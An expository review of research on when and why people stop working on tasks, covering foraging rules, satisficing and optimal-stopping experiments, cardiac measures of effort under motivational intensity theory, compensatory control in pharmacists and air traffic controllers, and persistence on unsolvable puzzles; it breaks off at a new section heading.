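| Leave the current set when | Prediction | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed time has passed | Equal time on both sets | Spent more time on the easier set |
| They have found a fixed number of words | More time on the harder set | Spent more time on the easier set |
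| A fixed time has passed since the last word | The same final wait on both sets, with no longer gap earlier in the visit | Waited longer before leaving the harder set, and often sat through longer gaps earlier |
| A time allowance runs out, after each word has extended it | More time on the easier set, but a shorter final wait there | Both, though the sizes didn't match |

The last of these is Green's rule, from Green (1984). The length of a visit is

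V = T + G × I,

where T is the starting allowance, G is the extra time each word earns and I is the number of words found. If T is 30 seconds and G is 18 seconds, someone who finds nothing leaves after 30 seconds, and someone who finds five words stays for two minutes. The final wait tends to be shorter on the easier set because words come more often there, so the person has probably found one shortly before the allowance runs out.

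Under this rule, nobody should leave within G seconds of finding a word, but students left within six seconds of finding one in 26% of visits to the easier set and 16% of visits to the harder set. The best-fitting model therefore combined Green's rule with a 10% chance of leaving straight after each word. Finding a word completes a small goal, which makes it a natural place to stop. Office workers also tend to switch tasks when they have just finished part of one.

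The combined model matched how students divided their time, how often they switched and how long they waited before leaving, although it underestimated the longest gaps between words. It also fitted a later experiment with 40 new students, after the researchers adjusted its settings only for the longer session and the new letters. This is better evidence than the fit to the original data, because a model with three adjustable numbers can partly be tuned to the results it was built on. Wilke and colleagues (2009) found that people used the same main cues to decide when to leave in an anagram task as in an earlier task about fishing ponds, so such rules may not be specific to words.

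### Does a better alternative make people leave sooner?

The experiment with 40 new students tested this by giving everyone the same medium-difficulty set of letters, paired with either an easier or a harder set. If people weigh the alternative, they should leave the medium set sooner when the other set is easier. Visits to the medium set lasted 113 seconds on average when the other set was easier and 125 seconds when it was harder, but the difference was far too small to be statistically significant. Visit lengths varied so much that the true effect of an easier alternative could plausibly be anything from shortening visits by about a minute to lengthening them by about 40 seconds. Payne and colleagues were rightly cautious about treating this as strong evidence that alternatives don't matter.

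The alternative did affect the total time people spent on the medium set, which was 384 of 840 seconds when the other set was easier and 448 seconds when it was harder. Green's rule would produce the same pattern even if people never compared the two sets. Someone following it leaves a harder set sooner because they find fewer words there, and so spends more of the session on the medium set. How people divide their time is therefore not enough to show whether they are considering the alternative.

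In a last experiment, 24 students earned 10 pence for each word they found in word-search puzzles and could see how many words remained in the current puzzle. Of 97 informed switches, 52 were to the puzzle with more words left, which is not reliably more than half. Poor returns seemed to matter even before people had seen the alternative. In the group with an easy and a hard puzzle, those who started on the hard one left after 54 seconds on average, compared with 311 seconds for those who started on the easy one. Those who started on the hard puzzle may have expected the other to be better.

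People in the waiting experiment mentioned earlier gave up sooner when the average reward rate was higher, as the opportunity-cost model predicts. But waiting takes little thought, so this doesn't show that alternatives make thinking feel more effortful. Embrey, Mason and colleagues examined the question for mental tasks in a 2024 conference talk, *The effect of opportunity costs on cognitive effort*. A direct test would give everyone the same puzzle, tell them exactly what they could earn by leaving, and vary only that amount. It would also need to make leaving final, unlike the experiment with two sets of letters, where students could always come back.

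## Experiments on when people stop searching

People also stop working because they have found something good enough. Someone looking for a flat decides after each viewing whether to take it or keep looking. Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to work out what standard people use and whether it is sensible. Someone solving a puzzle faces much the same decision when they have an answer but aren't sure of it.

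### Taking the first option that will do

Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed that people look at options one at a time and take the first that meets their aspiration level, the standard at which an option counts as good enough. He called this satisficing in 1956. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is enough and accept the first offer that reaches it, without estimating what the next buyer would pay. Economists had traditionally assumed that people compare all their options and pick the best, but Simon saw no evidence that people do this when a choice is at all complex.

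Satisficing, which means looking for a good option instead of the best one, can greatly reduce how much someone has to think through. Simon tried it on two chess positions. Eight moves by each player can unfold in about 10²⁴ ways, but he had to examine fewer than 100 of them when looking for a good move.

The aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A seller who gets no offers near $15,000 may gradually lower the price they will accept until an offer meets it, or they may keep the same price and look for more buyers. In Simon's account, the more persistent someone is, the more they widen the search instead of lowering the standard. A seller who knew the cost of finding another buyer could calculate how persistent to be, but Simon thought people usually don't know such costs.

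### What the best standard would be

Simon also worked out the best rule for a seller who does know how likely each offer is. They should accept any offer higher than what they would get, on average, by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day for five days, each is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $20,000, and the seller must sell by the fifth day.

| Day | Lowest offer to accept |
|---|---|
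| 1 | $14,800 |
| 2 | $13,900 |
| 3 | $12,500 |
| 4 | $10,000 |
| 5 | Any |

The calculation starts from the last day. The fifth offer will be $10,000 on average, so on day four the seller should accept anything above that. Half of the fourth day's offers will be above $10,000, and these average $15,000. Waiting on day three is therefore worth $12,500, the average of $10,000 and $15,000. Repeating this step gives the lowest acceptable price for each earlier day. Over the five days, that price falls slowly at first and then quickly.

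If there is no deadline but each further offer has a cost, the best standard stays the same throughout. Economists call it the reservation value, *r*, and it satisfies

E[max(*z* − *r*, 0)] = *c*,

where *z* is the next offer and *c* is the cost of getting it. The left side is the average improvement on *r* from one more offer. If each extra offer costs the seller $400, they should hold out for $16,000, and if it costs $1,600, they should accept $12,000. A seller following this rule behaves just like one who is satisficing. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the situation and see whether people's standards change as the formula requires.

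In the secretary problem, an employer interviews a known number of candidates in random order and can only rank each one against those before. They can't go back to a candidate they have rejected, and only hiring the best one counts as success. The best strategy is to reject about the first 37% and then hire the next candidate who is better than everyone so far.

To see why, suppose the employer skips *r* of *n* candidates and the best one is in a later position, *j*. The employer will get that far only if the best of the first *j* − 1 candidates was among those skipped, which has probability *r*/(*j* − 1). The best candidate is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance of success is

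(*r*/*n*) × [1/*r* + 1/(*r* + 1) + … + 1/(*n* − 1)].

For large *n*, this is close to −*x* ln *x*, where *x* is the fraction skipped. The chance of success is highest when *x* is 1/*e*, or about 0.37, and is then also about 37%.

### Stopping too early, and sometimes too late

Seale and Rapoport (1997), in *Sequential Decision Making with Relative Ranks*, tested people on the secretary problem, showing them only the ranks of the candidates so far. People tend to follow a strategy similar to the best one but start accepting candidates too early. Several studies, including Seale and Rapoport's, found no improvement over repeated rounds. In *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem* (2017), however, Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues showed people actual values instead of ranks, which let them learn over repeated rounds what a good value was. These participants improved substantially and came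 close to the best strategy.

The secretary problem is an odd model of most searches because choosing the second-best candidate is worth nothing. But people also stopped too early when they were paid more for better candidates, in the two experiments of *Sequential Observation and Selection with Rank-Dependent Payoffs*.

*A Linear Threshold Model for Optimal Stopping Behavior* (Baumann, Singmann and colleagues, 2020) used a more familiar task, buying a plane ticket. In the first experiment, 129 people each played 200 rounds. In each round they saw up to ten ticket prices one at a time, couldn't return to a ticket they had turned down, and had to take the tenth if they reached it. Prices averaged $180, with a standard deviation of $20, and participants practised with them beforehand. They earned more points the closer their ticket's price was to the lowest of the ten.

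On average, people stopped at ticket 4.7, while the best strategy would have stopped at 5.2. The difference is small because two opposite mistakes partly offset each other. People accepted early tickets too readily, but from about the seventh ticket they were too selective. At the ninth, the best strategy is to accept any price under $180, the average price of the last ticket, which means accepting half the time. People accepted only 28% of the time.

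Baumann and colleagues explain both mistakes with a simple rule. The highest price a person will accept rises by the same amount with each ticket, whereas the best threshold rises slowly at first and then quickly, like the house seller's in reverse. The rule also leaves room for inconsistency. The probability of accepting a ticket is

1 / (1 + exp[β(price − threshold)]),

where β measures how strictly the person follows the threshold. With β at 0.21, about the value that fitted the data, someone has a 74% chance of accepting a ticket $5 below their threshold. This model has three adjustable numbers, but it fitted almost as well as one with a separate threshold for every position.

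The second experiment, with about 270 people, tested whether people search longer when cheap tickets are rare than when they are common, as they should if they use a straight-line threshold. The best strategy is to search longer when cheap tickets are common. As predicted, people searched too long when cheap tickets were rare and stopped too early when they were common. A third experiment used realistic prices for 60 products from Amazon, and its 95 participants again accepted too readily at first and not readily enough later.

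### Recording choices during a search

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, found a way to record what people had looked at and when they decided to stop, which a final choice doesn't reveal. They showed people 10, 20 or 40 options, each a sum of money written in words as a string of additions and subtractions, so it took some work to find out what an option was worth. In an ordinary version of the task, 22 students missed the best option 38% of the time. With 40 options, each a long sum, they missed it 65% of the time and lost $7.12 on average.

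In the main experiment, 76 students could change their selection as often as they liked during a two-minute round. The computer paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment, which they learned only afterwards, so they had a reason to keep their selection on the best option they had found so far. Their successive selections show which amounts they considered too low to stop at.

For nearly 70% of the students, more than nine in ten switches were to a better option, which suggests that they worked through the sums one by one. They also tended to stop once they had found an amount above a certain level. Caplin and colleagues estimated this level at $9.54 for ten short sums, $15.54 for forty short sums, $6.36 for ten long sums and $10.84 for forty long sums. A fixed level correctly described 86% of decisions to stop or continue with short sums and 78% with long ones, compared with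 50% for guessing. A fixed time limit fitted poorly, because students who found a large amount straight away stopped quickly.

People mostly missed better options because they didn't get to them. If students had instead checked every sum and got some wrong, their typical error with forty short sums would have had to be about $3.50 to explain their choices, when the average option was worth only $4. They would also have switched to worse options more often than they did. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure and also found that they chose well among the items they had looked at.

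### Is stopping early a mistake?

Experimenters usually calculate the best strategy without counting the time and attention that searching takes. In a secretary problem with ten candidates, rejecting the first three and then hiring the next one who is better than those three gives a 39.9% chance of hiring the best and takes 7.0 interviews on average. Rejecting only the first two lowers the chance to 36.6% but takes 5.7 interviews. Rejecting two is better if avoiding an interview is worth more to the employer than about 2.5% of the value of hiring the best candidate. A participant who seems impatient may be counting time and attention that the experimenter left out. In the ticket experiment, the bonus came to at most two cents a round, so people had good reason to hurry.

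Stopping early is often cheap, too. Participants in that experiment earned only 6% less than the best strategy would have earned them.

Hidden costs can't explain everything, though. They should make people search less throughout, but the ticket buyers searched too long when cheap tickets were rare. In *Consumer Search*, Zwick, Rapoport and colleagues (2001) also found searches that were too long, when 97 business students looked for a flat. Students could return to an earlier flat, but it was less likely to be available the longer they waited. They looked at too few flats when visits were free, which a hidden cost could explain, but too many when each visit had a fee. A hidden cost on top of the fee should have made them stop before the calculated best point. Zwick and colleagues argue that people react to patterns in the sequence of flats that they should ignore.

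Effort alone also doesn't easily explain when the students adding up sums stopped searching. They accepted less when the sums were longer, as the reservation-value formula predicts. But they also held out for more when there were more options, while the formula gives the same threshold for ten options as for forty. In the ordinary version of the task, their threshold for short sums was $10.05 with ten options and $16.38 with forty. Under the formula, the first threshold is best if checking a sum takes effort worth about 32 cents, and the second if it takes effort worth about 7 cents. It is hard to see why checking the same sum would take less than a quarter of the effort when more sums were on the screen. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may have applied a habit from everyday life, where looking through a larger selection also teaches them what is available.

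Some early stopping is therefore probably sensible, but people seem to set their standards using rough rules that work well enough in most situations, much as Simon thought.

### Settling for a weaker answer

Someone working on a single problem can also lower their standard for an answer as time passes. Ackerman (2013), in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, gave 44 students sets of three words, such as PINE, CRAB and SAUCE, and asked for a fourth that goes with each of them (APPLE). After three seconds, and every 15 seconds after that, students rated their confidence in the answer they were considering. Half of them also had a "don't know" button.

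Students grew more confident as they worked on a problem, but they were least confident in the answers that took them longest. Ackerman proposes that the confidence students require before answering falls as time passes. In the group with the "don't know" button, early confidence averaged 33% on the second-quickest quarter of problems, and students kept working. On the slowest quarter, final confidence also averaged 33%, but students were then willing to submit their answers.

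Harder problems take longer and leave people less sure, so they could produce much the same pattern without any change in standards. People may also become less confident because they notice that an answer took a long time. However, students with a fixed standard and a "don't know" button should have used the button for these weak answers. Most did use it, after 57 seconds on average, but they still submitted slow answers in which they had little confidence. Ackerman (2014), in *The diminishing criterion model for metacognitive regulation of time investment*, found that low incentives and time pressure made people compromise more as time passed, which fits a falling standard better than problem difficulty alone.

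Lowering the threshold over time can make sense, because a problem that has already taken a minute is probably hard. Bhui (2019) found that a falling threshold fitted most participants' decisions better than a fixed one, and that only a falling threshold correctly predicted how rarely they took an extremely long time.

Confidence fell in the same way on the word analogies described earlier, but Ackerman found no such fall on general-knowledge questions, such as how many keys a piano has. The students adding up sums didn't lower their standard over time either, even though doing so was the best strategy because later selections were less likely to count. This may be because they could learn little about the unchecked sums from the time they had already spent, whereas a long struggle with an analogy suggests that more time won't produce a better answer.

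People may also settle for a weak answer because they are reluctant to give none. Ackerman gave 63 people a bonus of 60 pence and took away four pence for each wrong answer, while correct answers earned nothing extra. Clicking "I don't know" every time would have kept the whole bonus for almost no work, but only one person did that. On average, participants clicked it on 23% of problems, compared with 12% when correct answers earned as much as wrong ones lost. They may have felt that the experimenter was paying them to answer.

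### When there is nothing to accept yet

Flats, tickets and sums exist before the searcher reaches them, but a solver has to come up with each candidate answer. Rejecting CLEAR as a solution to CALLER doesn't produce another word to consider. A failed attempt may help with the next one, for example by ruling out a pair of letters, whereas turning down a ticket doesn't change the price of the next.

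Search tasks also tend to guarantee that people will find something. Someone who turned down nine tickets still got the tenth. These experiments therefore show how good an option has to be before people accept it, but not how long people would keep searching if they found nothing to accept. Ackerman's word problems come closer to testing this, because students had to think of the fourth word themselves, but she had checked beforehand that students could solve every problem.

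## Experiments on how hard people try as tasks get harder or longer

People can stop trying without leaving a task. Someone who gives up on CALLER after two minutes might still look at it until time runs out, and a stopwatch would record five minutes of persistence. To measure effort at a given moment, psychologists have mostly monitored the heart. The theory behind most of this work predicts that effort rises as a task gets harder and then suddenly drops. Research on demanding jobs, such as air traffic control, suggests instead that people change how they work before they stop.

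### Effort up to a ceiling

Brehm and Self proposed motivational intensity theory in 1989. They assumed that people avoid wasting effort and so put in only as much as a task seems to need. People therefore try harder as a task gets harder, but only up to a ceiling called potential motivation, which is the most effort that success is worth to them. If the task seems to need more than this, or looks impossible, the theory predicts that they will stop trying. Gendolla and Richter relied on this theory when they objected that opportunity costs only help to set the ceiling.

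Suppose that an effort of *e* costs *e*², that success is worth 16 with a low reward and 64 with a high one, and that anything less than the required effort earns nothing. The person should then try only if the square of the required effort is less than the reward, so the required effort must be below 4 for the low reward and below 8 for the high one.

| Effort the task needs | Effort with the low reward | Effort with the high reward |
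|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |
| No amount is enough | 0 | 0 |

On a graph, effort would rise along the same straight line for both rewards, then drop to zero at 4 for the low reward and at 8 for the high one. At the two easiest levels, quadrupling the reward doesn't change effort. The expected value of control theory predicts the same pattern when success takes a fixed amount of effort, as it does here. In the earlier table for that theory, a larger reward was enough to raise effort because each increase in intensity made success a little more likely.

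When people can't tell how hard a task is, or can choose their own standard because they are told only to do their best, motivational intensity theory predicts that the importance of success directly determines their effort. A cost-benefit calculation also predicts more effort for a larger reward. If the required effort is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, each unit of effort adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, and the best choice is an effort of 0.8 for the low reward and 3.2 for the high one.

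### Measuring effort from the heart

Performance is a poor measure of effort because it also depends on ability, and people's own reports of their effort are ambiguous. Researchers in this field therefore prefer the pre-ejection period, the time between the start of electrical activity in the heart's left ventricle and the opening of the valve that lets blood into the aorta. *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort* (Gendolla, 2025) reports that it lasts about 100 milliseconds at rest. The period shortens when the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, makes the heart contract more forcefully.

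Systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure in the arteries, is easier to measure than the pre-ejection period, but it also depends on how much the blood vessels resist the flow. Heart rate is noisier because a second branch of the nervous system can slow the heart independently. Researchers still record both because the pre-ejection period can change without any change in effort, if the amount of blood filling the heart or the pressure it pumps against changes.

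In a typical experiment, participants rest, then work for about five minutes, and the researchers calculate how much each measure changed from rest to work. They conclude that a participant gave up, or "disengaged", if their heart barely responded during the task, even though they were still nominally working.

That inference isn't always safe. In *Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on effort during a working-memory task*, Framorando, Cai and colleagues (2021) applied weak electrical stimulation to people's prefrontal cortex before a demanding version of the n-back task. After one type of stimulation, an interval closely related to the pre-ejection period shortened by about five milliseconds. It barely changed after another type or after a sham treatment, and the researchers took this as a sign that people in those two conditions had disengaged. But those people answered correctly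 81% of the time after the other type of stimulation and 75% after the sham, compared with 77% for the people who were supposedly still trying. Someone who had given up on a demanding memory task probably couldn't do that well. The measure may have missed some of their effort, or the difference in how much the interval shortened may be due to chance, since the sample was small and the result only just reached statistical significance.

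### The rise and the drop

Richter, Friedrich and Gendolla (2008), in *Task difficulty effects on cardiac activity*, tested 64 people on a memory task with four levels of difficulty, the last impossible. Effort, as measured by the responses of the pre-ejection period and systolic blood pressure, rose over the first three levels but was low on the fourth.

The experiment had no difficulty level between the hardest achievable task and the impossible one, so it can't show how sharply effort drops. Most cost-benefit theories, including the expected value of control, also predict little effort on an impossible task.

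Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) later tested the rising part of the curve in *A well-powered test of task difficulty effects on cardiovascular indicators*, responding to concerns that earlier studies were too small. They gave 114 young adults either an easy or a difficult memory task. The pre-ejection period, blood pressure and heart rate all responded more strongly to the difficult task, in both men and women. The study doesn't show when people give up, because it used only two difficulty levels, both of them possible.

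Better evidence on giving up comes from experiments that make the same task seem harder or easier. In an experiment by Wright and Dill, described by Framorando and colleagues, participants first learned that they had done well or badly on a task compared with other people. They then had to beat either 15% or 85% of earlier participants on a second task. Participants who thought they were good at it put in more effort when the standard was high, while those who thought they were bad at it put in more effort when the standard was low, apparently because the high one seemed out of reach. Both groups faced the same standards but had different beliefs about their own ability, so the result shows the effect of expectancy.

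Mood also affects how hard people try at different levels of difficulty. Gendolla's review covers 25 years of studies, many from his own laboratory, in which films, music or memories put people in a happy or sad mood before a short task. Systolic blood pressure rose more in sad people on easy tasks and more in happy people on difficult ones. When a task was obviously impossible, it rose little in either group. Gendolla suggests that people use their mood as information about difficulty, so a sad person finds an easy task more demanding and a difficult one too demanding.

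Two details support this. The moods didn't affect the heart until people had a task to do, and they stopped affecting effort when people had another explanation for how they felt. If sadness simply drained or energised people, it would be hard to explain why its effect reverses. Gendolla says fatigue works in much the same way, so a tired person should try harder than a rested one on an easy task and give up sooner on a difficult one. If fatigue is a rising opportunity cost, the earlier quitting is easier to explain than the extra effort.

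### Does importance only set the ceiling?

If a task's importance only limits the most effort people will make, it should have little effect on easy tasks. Mazeres, Brinkmann and Richter (2019) tested this in *Implicit achievement motive limits the impact of task difficulty* with 68 people who had either a strong or a weak drive to achieve. Both groups showed little heart response to easy arithmetic, but the group with the stronger drive showed a larger response than the other group to difficult arithmetic. This fits a higher limit on effort in that group, although people with a strong drive to achieve may differ in other ways, such as having had more practice at arithmetic.

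The same kind of drive should matter more when people don't know how hard a task is. Richter, Mazeres and Brinkmann (2021), in *Clarity of task difficulty moderates the impact of the explicit achievement motive*, asked people to squeeze a handle with a required force. The force was always about that of a weak handshake for some people and changed unpredictably between squeezes for others. People who described themselves as more driven squeezed harder only when the force was unpredictable. However, the direct comparison had only 20 people in each group and about a one-in-three chance of detecting the expected difference.

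Two recent experiments tried to change how much people valued a reward by stimulating the left or right prefrontal cortex. Framorando, Delobel and Razzetto (2025), in *Effect of Brain Stimulation on Effort Is Task Dependent*, tested 41 women, and Framorando and Razzetto (2026), in *High‐Definition tDCS of the DLPFC*, tested 87 men and women. In both experiments, the side stimulated affected the pre-ejection period only when people did a task at their own pace, not when they did an easy task with a fixed standard.

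Motivational intensity theory predicts this result, but so do other theories. The self-paced task paid three times as much for a correct answer in under about half a second as for a slower one. In the easy task, participants had three and a half seconds for each answer and only had to get more than half right. A person who cared more about money had a reason to try harder only in the self-paced task, so expected value of control theory predicts the same result. The 2026 experiment also had no sham treatment, so the stimulation may have lowered effort in one group instead of raising it in the other. An earlier study from the same line of research found a contrasting pattern in men.

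### Results that don't fit

The chapter *Three Decades of Research on Motivational Intensity Theory* (Richter, Gendolla and Wright, 2016) concludes that most research supports the theory but that some findings don't fit. One mixed result comes from *Impact of pain on mental effort assessed as cardiovascular reactivity*. Painful stimulation made a mental task seem harder, and blood pressure and heart rate responded as predicted. The pre-ejection period, supposedly the best measure of effort, matched the prediction only in the first minute under one scoring method and not at all under another.

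*Evidence Against the Primacy of Energy Conservation* (Stanek and Richter, 2016) offers a more direct challenge by measuring force itself. In the experiment, 15 women squeezed a handle 20 times. Before each squeeze, a screen showed a target of either 100 newtons, which was easy, or 500, which was far beyond any of them. The strongest had managed 298 newtons in earlier trials, whose instructions said they were free not to squeeze if a target seemed out of reach.

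If people avoided all wasted effort, they would have squeezed with 100 newtons in the easy trials and not at all in the impossible ones. Instead, they averaged 135 newtons in the easy trials and 76 in the impossible ones. Two more experiments, with 80 and 20 students, used four levels of difficulty and small payments for success. People again squeezed harder as the target rose, exceeded every target they could reach, and squeezed less, but did not stop, when the target was impossible. Stanek and Richter also combined the results of earlier published studies and found no support for complete disengagement there.

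The extra force on easy trials makes sense as a safety margin, since nobody can squeeze with exactly 100 newtons and falling slightly short means failing. The force on impossible trials is harder to justify, but a two-second squeeze takes little effort, and participants may have felt silly sitting still when the task was to squeeze.

### How an average can hide a sudden stop

Participants varied too much for the average of 76 newtons to show how hard a typical one squeezed. The standard error that Stanek and Richter report implies a standard deviation of about 86 newtons, which is larger than the average itself. The average would also have been 76 if six of the 15 women had squeezed with 190 newtons, close to the group's average maximum, and the other nine hadn't squeezed at all. The real split was probably less extreme, since those numbers would give a slightly larger standard deviation,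 but some people may well have disengaged completely while others kept trying.

The same problem affects experiments that look for the predicted drop in effort as tasks get harder. Suppose five people have effort ceilings of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and each makes exactly the effort a task requires, or none if the task requires more than their ceiling.

| Effort the task needs | People still trying | Average effort |
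|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.0 |

The average rises, levels off and then declines, even though each of the five stops abruptly. A researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that people lose interest gradually.

Averages can also hide opposite reactions to difficulty. In *Individual Differences in Action-State Orientation Moderate Task Difficulty Effects*, Bouzidi and Gendolla gave people an easy or a difficult memory task. "Action-oriented" people, who find it easier to put their intentions into practice, had a stronger heart response to the difficult task, while "state-oriented" people had a stronger response to the easy one. Averaging the two groups together could have made difficulty seem to have little effect.

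Averaging over time causes a similar problem within one person. If someone's pre-ejection period shortens by ten milliseconds for two minutes and then returns to its resting level for three, the average change over the five minutes is four milliseconds. Someone who tried moderately throughout could have the same average. To detect a sudden stop, researchers need to test each person at many levels of difficulty and track them minute by minute.

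### Protecting the main goal

Five-minute tasks are also weak evidence about what happens over a working day. Hockey's compensatory control theory (1997) deals with people who have to keep performing under heavy load, noise or lack of sleep. According to 1cademy's *Compensatory Control Model*, people handle well-practised work more or less automatically until an "effort monitor" detects that the demands exceed what this routine control can manage. A higher level of control then takes over, and the person can put in more effort to protect their performance. They can't keep this up indefinitely, so they can also lower the goal or use a method that takes less effort.

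Performance on the main task can therefore look normal while something else gets worse. Hockey called these hidden losses latent decrements. People may neglect secondary tasks, check less, or choose methods that require them to hold less in memory. They may also keep up their standards but feel strain and tiredness afterwards. In the model Szalma and Teo (2012) describe, people feel more stressed and try harder to compensate at stress levels too low to affect their performance.

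Suppose a pharmacist takes two minutes to prepare a prescription and one minute to check it, so 20 prescriptions fill an hour. If 30 arrive in an hour, the pharmacist can still prepare them all by skipping the checks. Suppose also that one prescription in 100 contains a mistake before checking, and that checking catches nine mistakes out of ten. Over a three-hour shift of 90 prescriptions, skipping the checks raises the expected number of mistakes that reach patients from 0.09 to 0.9. There is still about a 40% chance that the shift will pass without a mistake reaching a patient. A manager who counted finished prescriptions, or even complaints, could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

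Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (1999) studied three Russian cosmonauts who worked on a computer simulation of a space flight while in isolation. Their performance slipped at times but was mostly good as long as there was no emergency. This fits the idea that people protect their main task under strain. But the study had only three participants, and checking less would matter most in an emergency.

### How air traffic controllers cope with more traffic

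Air traffic controllers are the classic example of people changing their methods as a task gets harder. Sperandio (1978), in *Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-Load*, argued that some ways of handling the same traffic require less effort than others. As traffic increases, controllers use these easier procedures more often and relax some of the standards they had set for themselves. The easier procedures reduce their workload and so delay overload.

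According to the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), Sperandio first showed in 1971 that air traffic controllers spent less time on each aircraft when traffic increased unexpectedly. They can also drop less important tasks, leave more space between aircraft, hold them in a stack or keep them out of the sector. These methods protect safety, the main goal, but cause delays and reduce capacity. Controllers who don't adapt in any of these ways may start making errors as traffic grows.

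The amount of traffic is therefore a poor measure of how hard a controller is working. A controller who cuts the time spent on each aircraft from six minutes to four can handle 15 an hour instead of ten with the same 60 minutes of work. A researcher who expected effort to rise with traffic might find no increase and wrongly conclude that the controller had reached a ceiling. Sperandio suggested using changes in procedure as an indirect sign of load.

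It is less clear that controllers change methods to save effort. They may simply be short of time, like the pharmacist, or the simpler procedures may work better in busy airspace even when the controller isn't tired. The National Research Council notes that controllers may change procedures to keep their performance acceptable rather than to make the work feel easier. To separate these explanations, a researcher could keep the traffic constant and tire the controllers another way, such as by keeping them awake for a night. If they still switched to methods that take less effort, lack of time could not be the only reason.

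### Stopping or changing the method

Motivational intensity theory predicts that people stop abruptly, whereas compensatory control predicts that they change methods first. These predictions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the abrupt stop assumes that the goal and the method stay the same. In the earlier low-reward example, the reward is 16 and the burden of effort equals the effort squared. Suppose people in that example also have an easier method, which needs half the effort but produces a result worth only 10.

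| Effort the careful method needs | Net value of the careful method | Net value of the cheaper method | Best choice | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 9 | Careful method | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.75 | Cheaper method | 1.5 |
| 5 | −9 | 3.75 | Cheaper method | 2.5 |
| 6 | −20 | 1 | Cheaper method | 3 |
| 7 | −33 | −2.25 | Stop | 0 |

If only the careful method were available, this person would quit once it required an effort of more than 4. When they can also use the easier method, they switch to it at about 2.8, while the careful method is still worthwhile, and keep going until the careful method would have required more than about 6.3.

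Effort therefore drops twice, but the person quits only at the second drop. A researcher who measured the pre-ejection period without watching what the person did could mistake the first drop for disengagement. Similarly, when a language model's reasoning trace gets shorter on a very hard problem, the model might have given up or be trying a less demanding approach.

The evidence for each theory also comes from situations that favor its prediction. In the heart and grip experiments, participants usually had one short task, a fixed standard and little to lose by failing. They had few ways to do a memory task with less effort, so if it became too hard they could only keep trying or stop. Controllers have a range of procedures, some standards they set themselves, and aircraft in the air that they can't abandon. People are most likely to stop abruptly when a task is pass or fail and they can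 see that success is out of reach or not worth the effort. They are more likely to change their method when the work goes on for hours, a partial result has some value, and stopping would cause losses or embarrassment.

An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same long task and telling only half of them about an easier way to do it. Participants could leave at any time, and the researchers would record which method they used as well as their heart activity. If the easier method matters as much as the table suggests, people who know about it should stay longer, and some should start using it while they are still able to use the more careful method.

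## Timed persistence on unsolvable puzzles

Heart measures show how hard someone is trying at a given moment, but not how long they would keep going. To measure persistence, psychologists often give people an unsolvable puzzle without telling them it can't be solved, then record how long they work, or how many attempts they make, before quitting. Everyone who stops has given up, whereas good solvers would finish an ordinary puzzle early and never have to decide whether to quit.

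Some of these puzzles are scrambled letters that can't be rearranged into a word. Others are line drawings that people must trace without lifting the pencil or going over any line twice. A square with both diagonals drawn in can't be traced this way, because three lines meet at each of its four corners, and no drawing can be traced if more than two points have an odd number of lines. Someone who doesn't know this rule may keep trying for a long time because the drawing looks easy.

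### When an "easy" puzzle won't come out

In 1961 the psychologist Norman Feather gave 89 male undergraduates an impossible tracing puzzle and told them it tested important abilities. After each failure, a student could take a fresh copy of the same puzzle or move on to a different one, which might be easier or harder. Feather told half the students they had a 70% chance of solving the first puzzle and the other half they had a 5% chance, though he had made up both numbers. He also scored stories the students wrote to measure how strongly each one wanted to achieve, and he measured how anxious each one was about tests.

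How long students persisted depended on the combination of their motives and the stated odds, neither of which made a reliable difference alone. Weiner (1969) reported in *Thoughts and Actions Associated with Achievement Motivation* that students with a strong achievement motive persisted longer when they were failing at a puzzle they had been told was easy, while those with a weak one persisted longer when they had been told it was very difficult.

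Feather had predicted this from John Atkinson's theory of achievement motivation, in which the pull of a task is

(S − F) × P × (1 − P).

S is the strength of the person's wish to succeed, F is the strength of their wish to avoid failing, and P is their estimate of their chance of success. The formula includes 1 − P because Atkinson assumed that success is worth more on a harder task. P × (1 − P) is 0.21 when P is 70%, rises to 0.25 at 50% and falls to about 0.05 at 5%.

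For a student who mainly wants to succeed, S is larger than F. If he first puts his chance of solving the puzzle at 70%, his early failures lower that estimate towards 50%, so the puzzle becomes more attractive at first, then less. If he starts at 5%, each failure makes it less attractive. For a student who mainly fears failing, the expression is negative, so he wants to avoid the puzzle and stays only for other reasons, such as to help the experimenter. He wants to avoid it most when he puts his chance at 50%. An "easy" puzzle therefore becomes more unpleasant as he keeps failing it, while he isn't ashamed to fail one that hardly anyone solves.

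A simple stopping rule with a fixed prize predicts that a lower chance of success always makes quitting more attractive, so it can't explain the anxious students. On average, Payne and Duggan's participants did work longer when a puzzle was more likely to be solvable, but some of them could have done the opposite.

Feather's pattern has had only patchy support since. In *Persistence at a difficult task with alternative task of intermediate difficulty* (Feather, 1963), 60 men failed repeatedly at an insoluble task described as very difficult, and could switch to a similar, moderately difficult one at any time. Atkinson's theory implies that the men who mainly wanted to succeed should have switched sooner than the anxious men, but the two groups didn't reliably differ. Among the men who mainly wanted to succeed, those who initially rated their chances higher persisted longer, but the anxious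 men showed no such relationship.

Studies of how long students stay in an exam room have also disagreed. Atkinson and Litwin found in 1960 that men with a stronger achievement motive stayed longer in a final exam. Smith found in 1964 that students whose wish to succeed outweighed their anxiety left a mid-term exam slightly earlier. He suggested that his exam had been too easy to keep them in the room. That explanation fits the theory, but he proposed it after seeing the result.

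### Resisting sweets, then quitting

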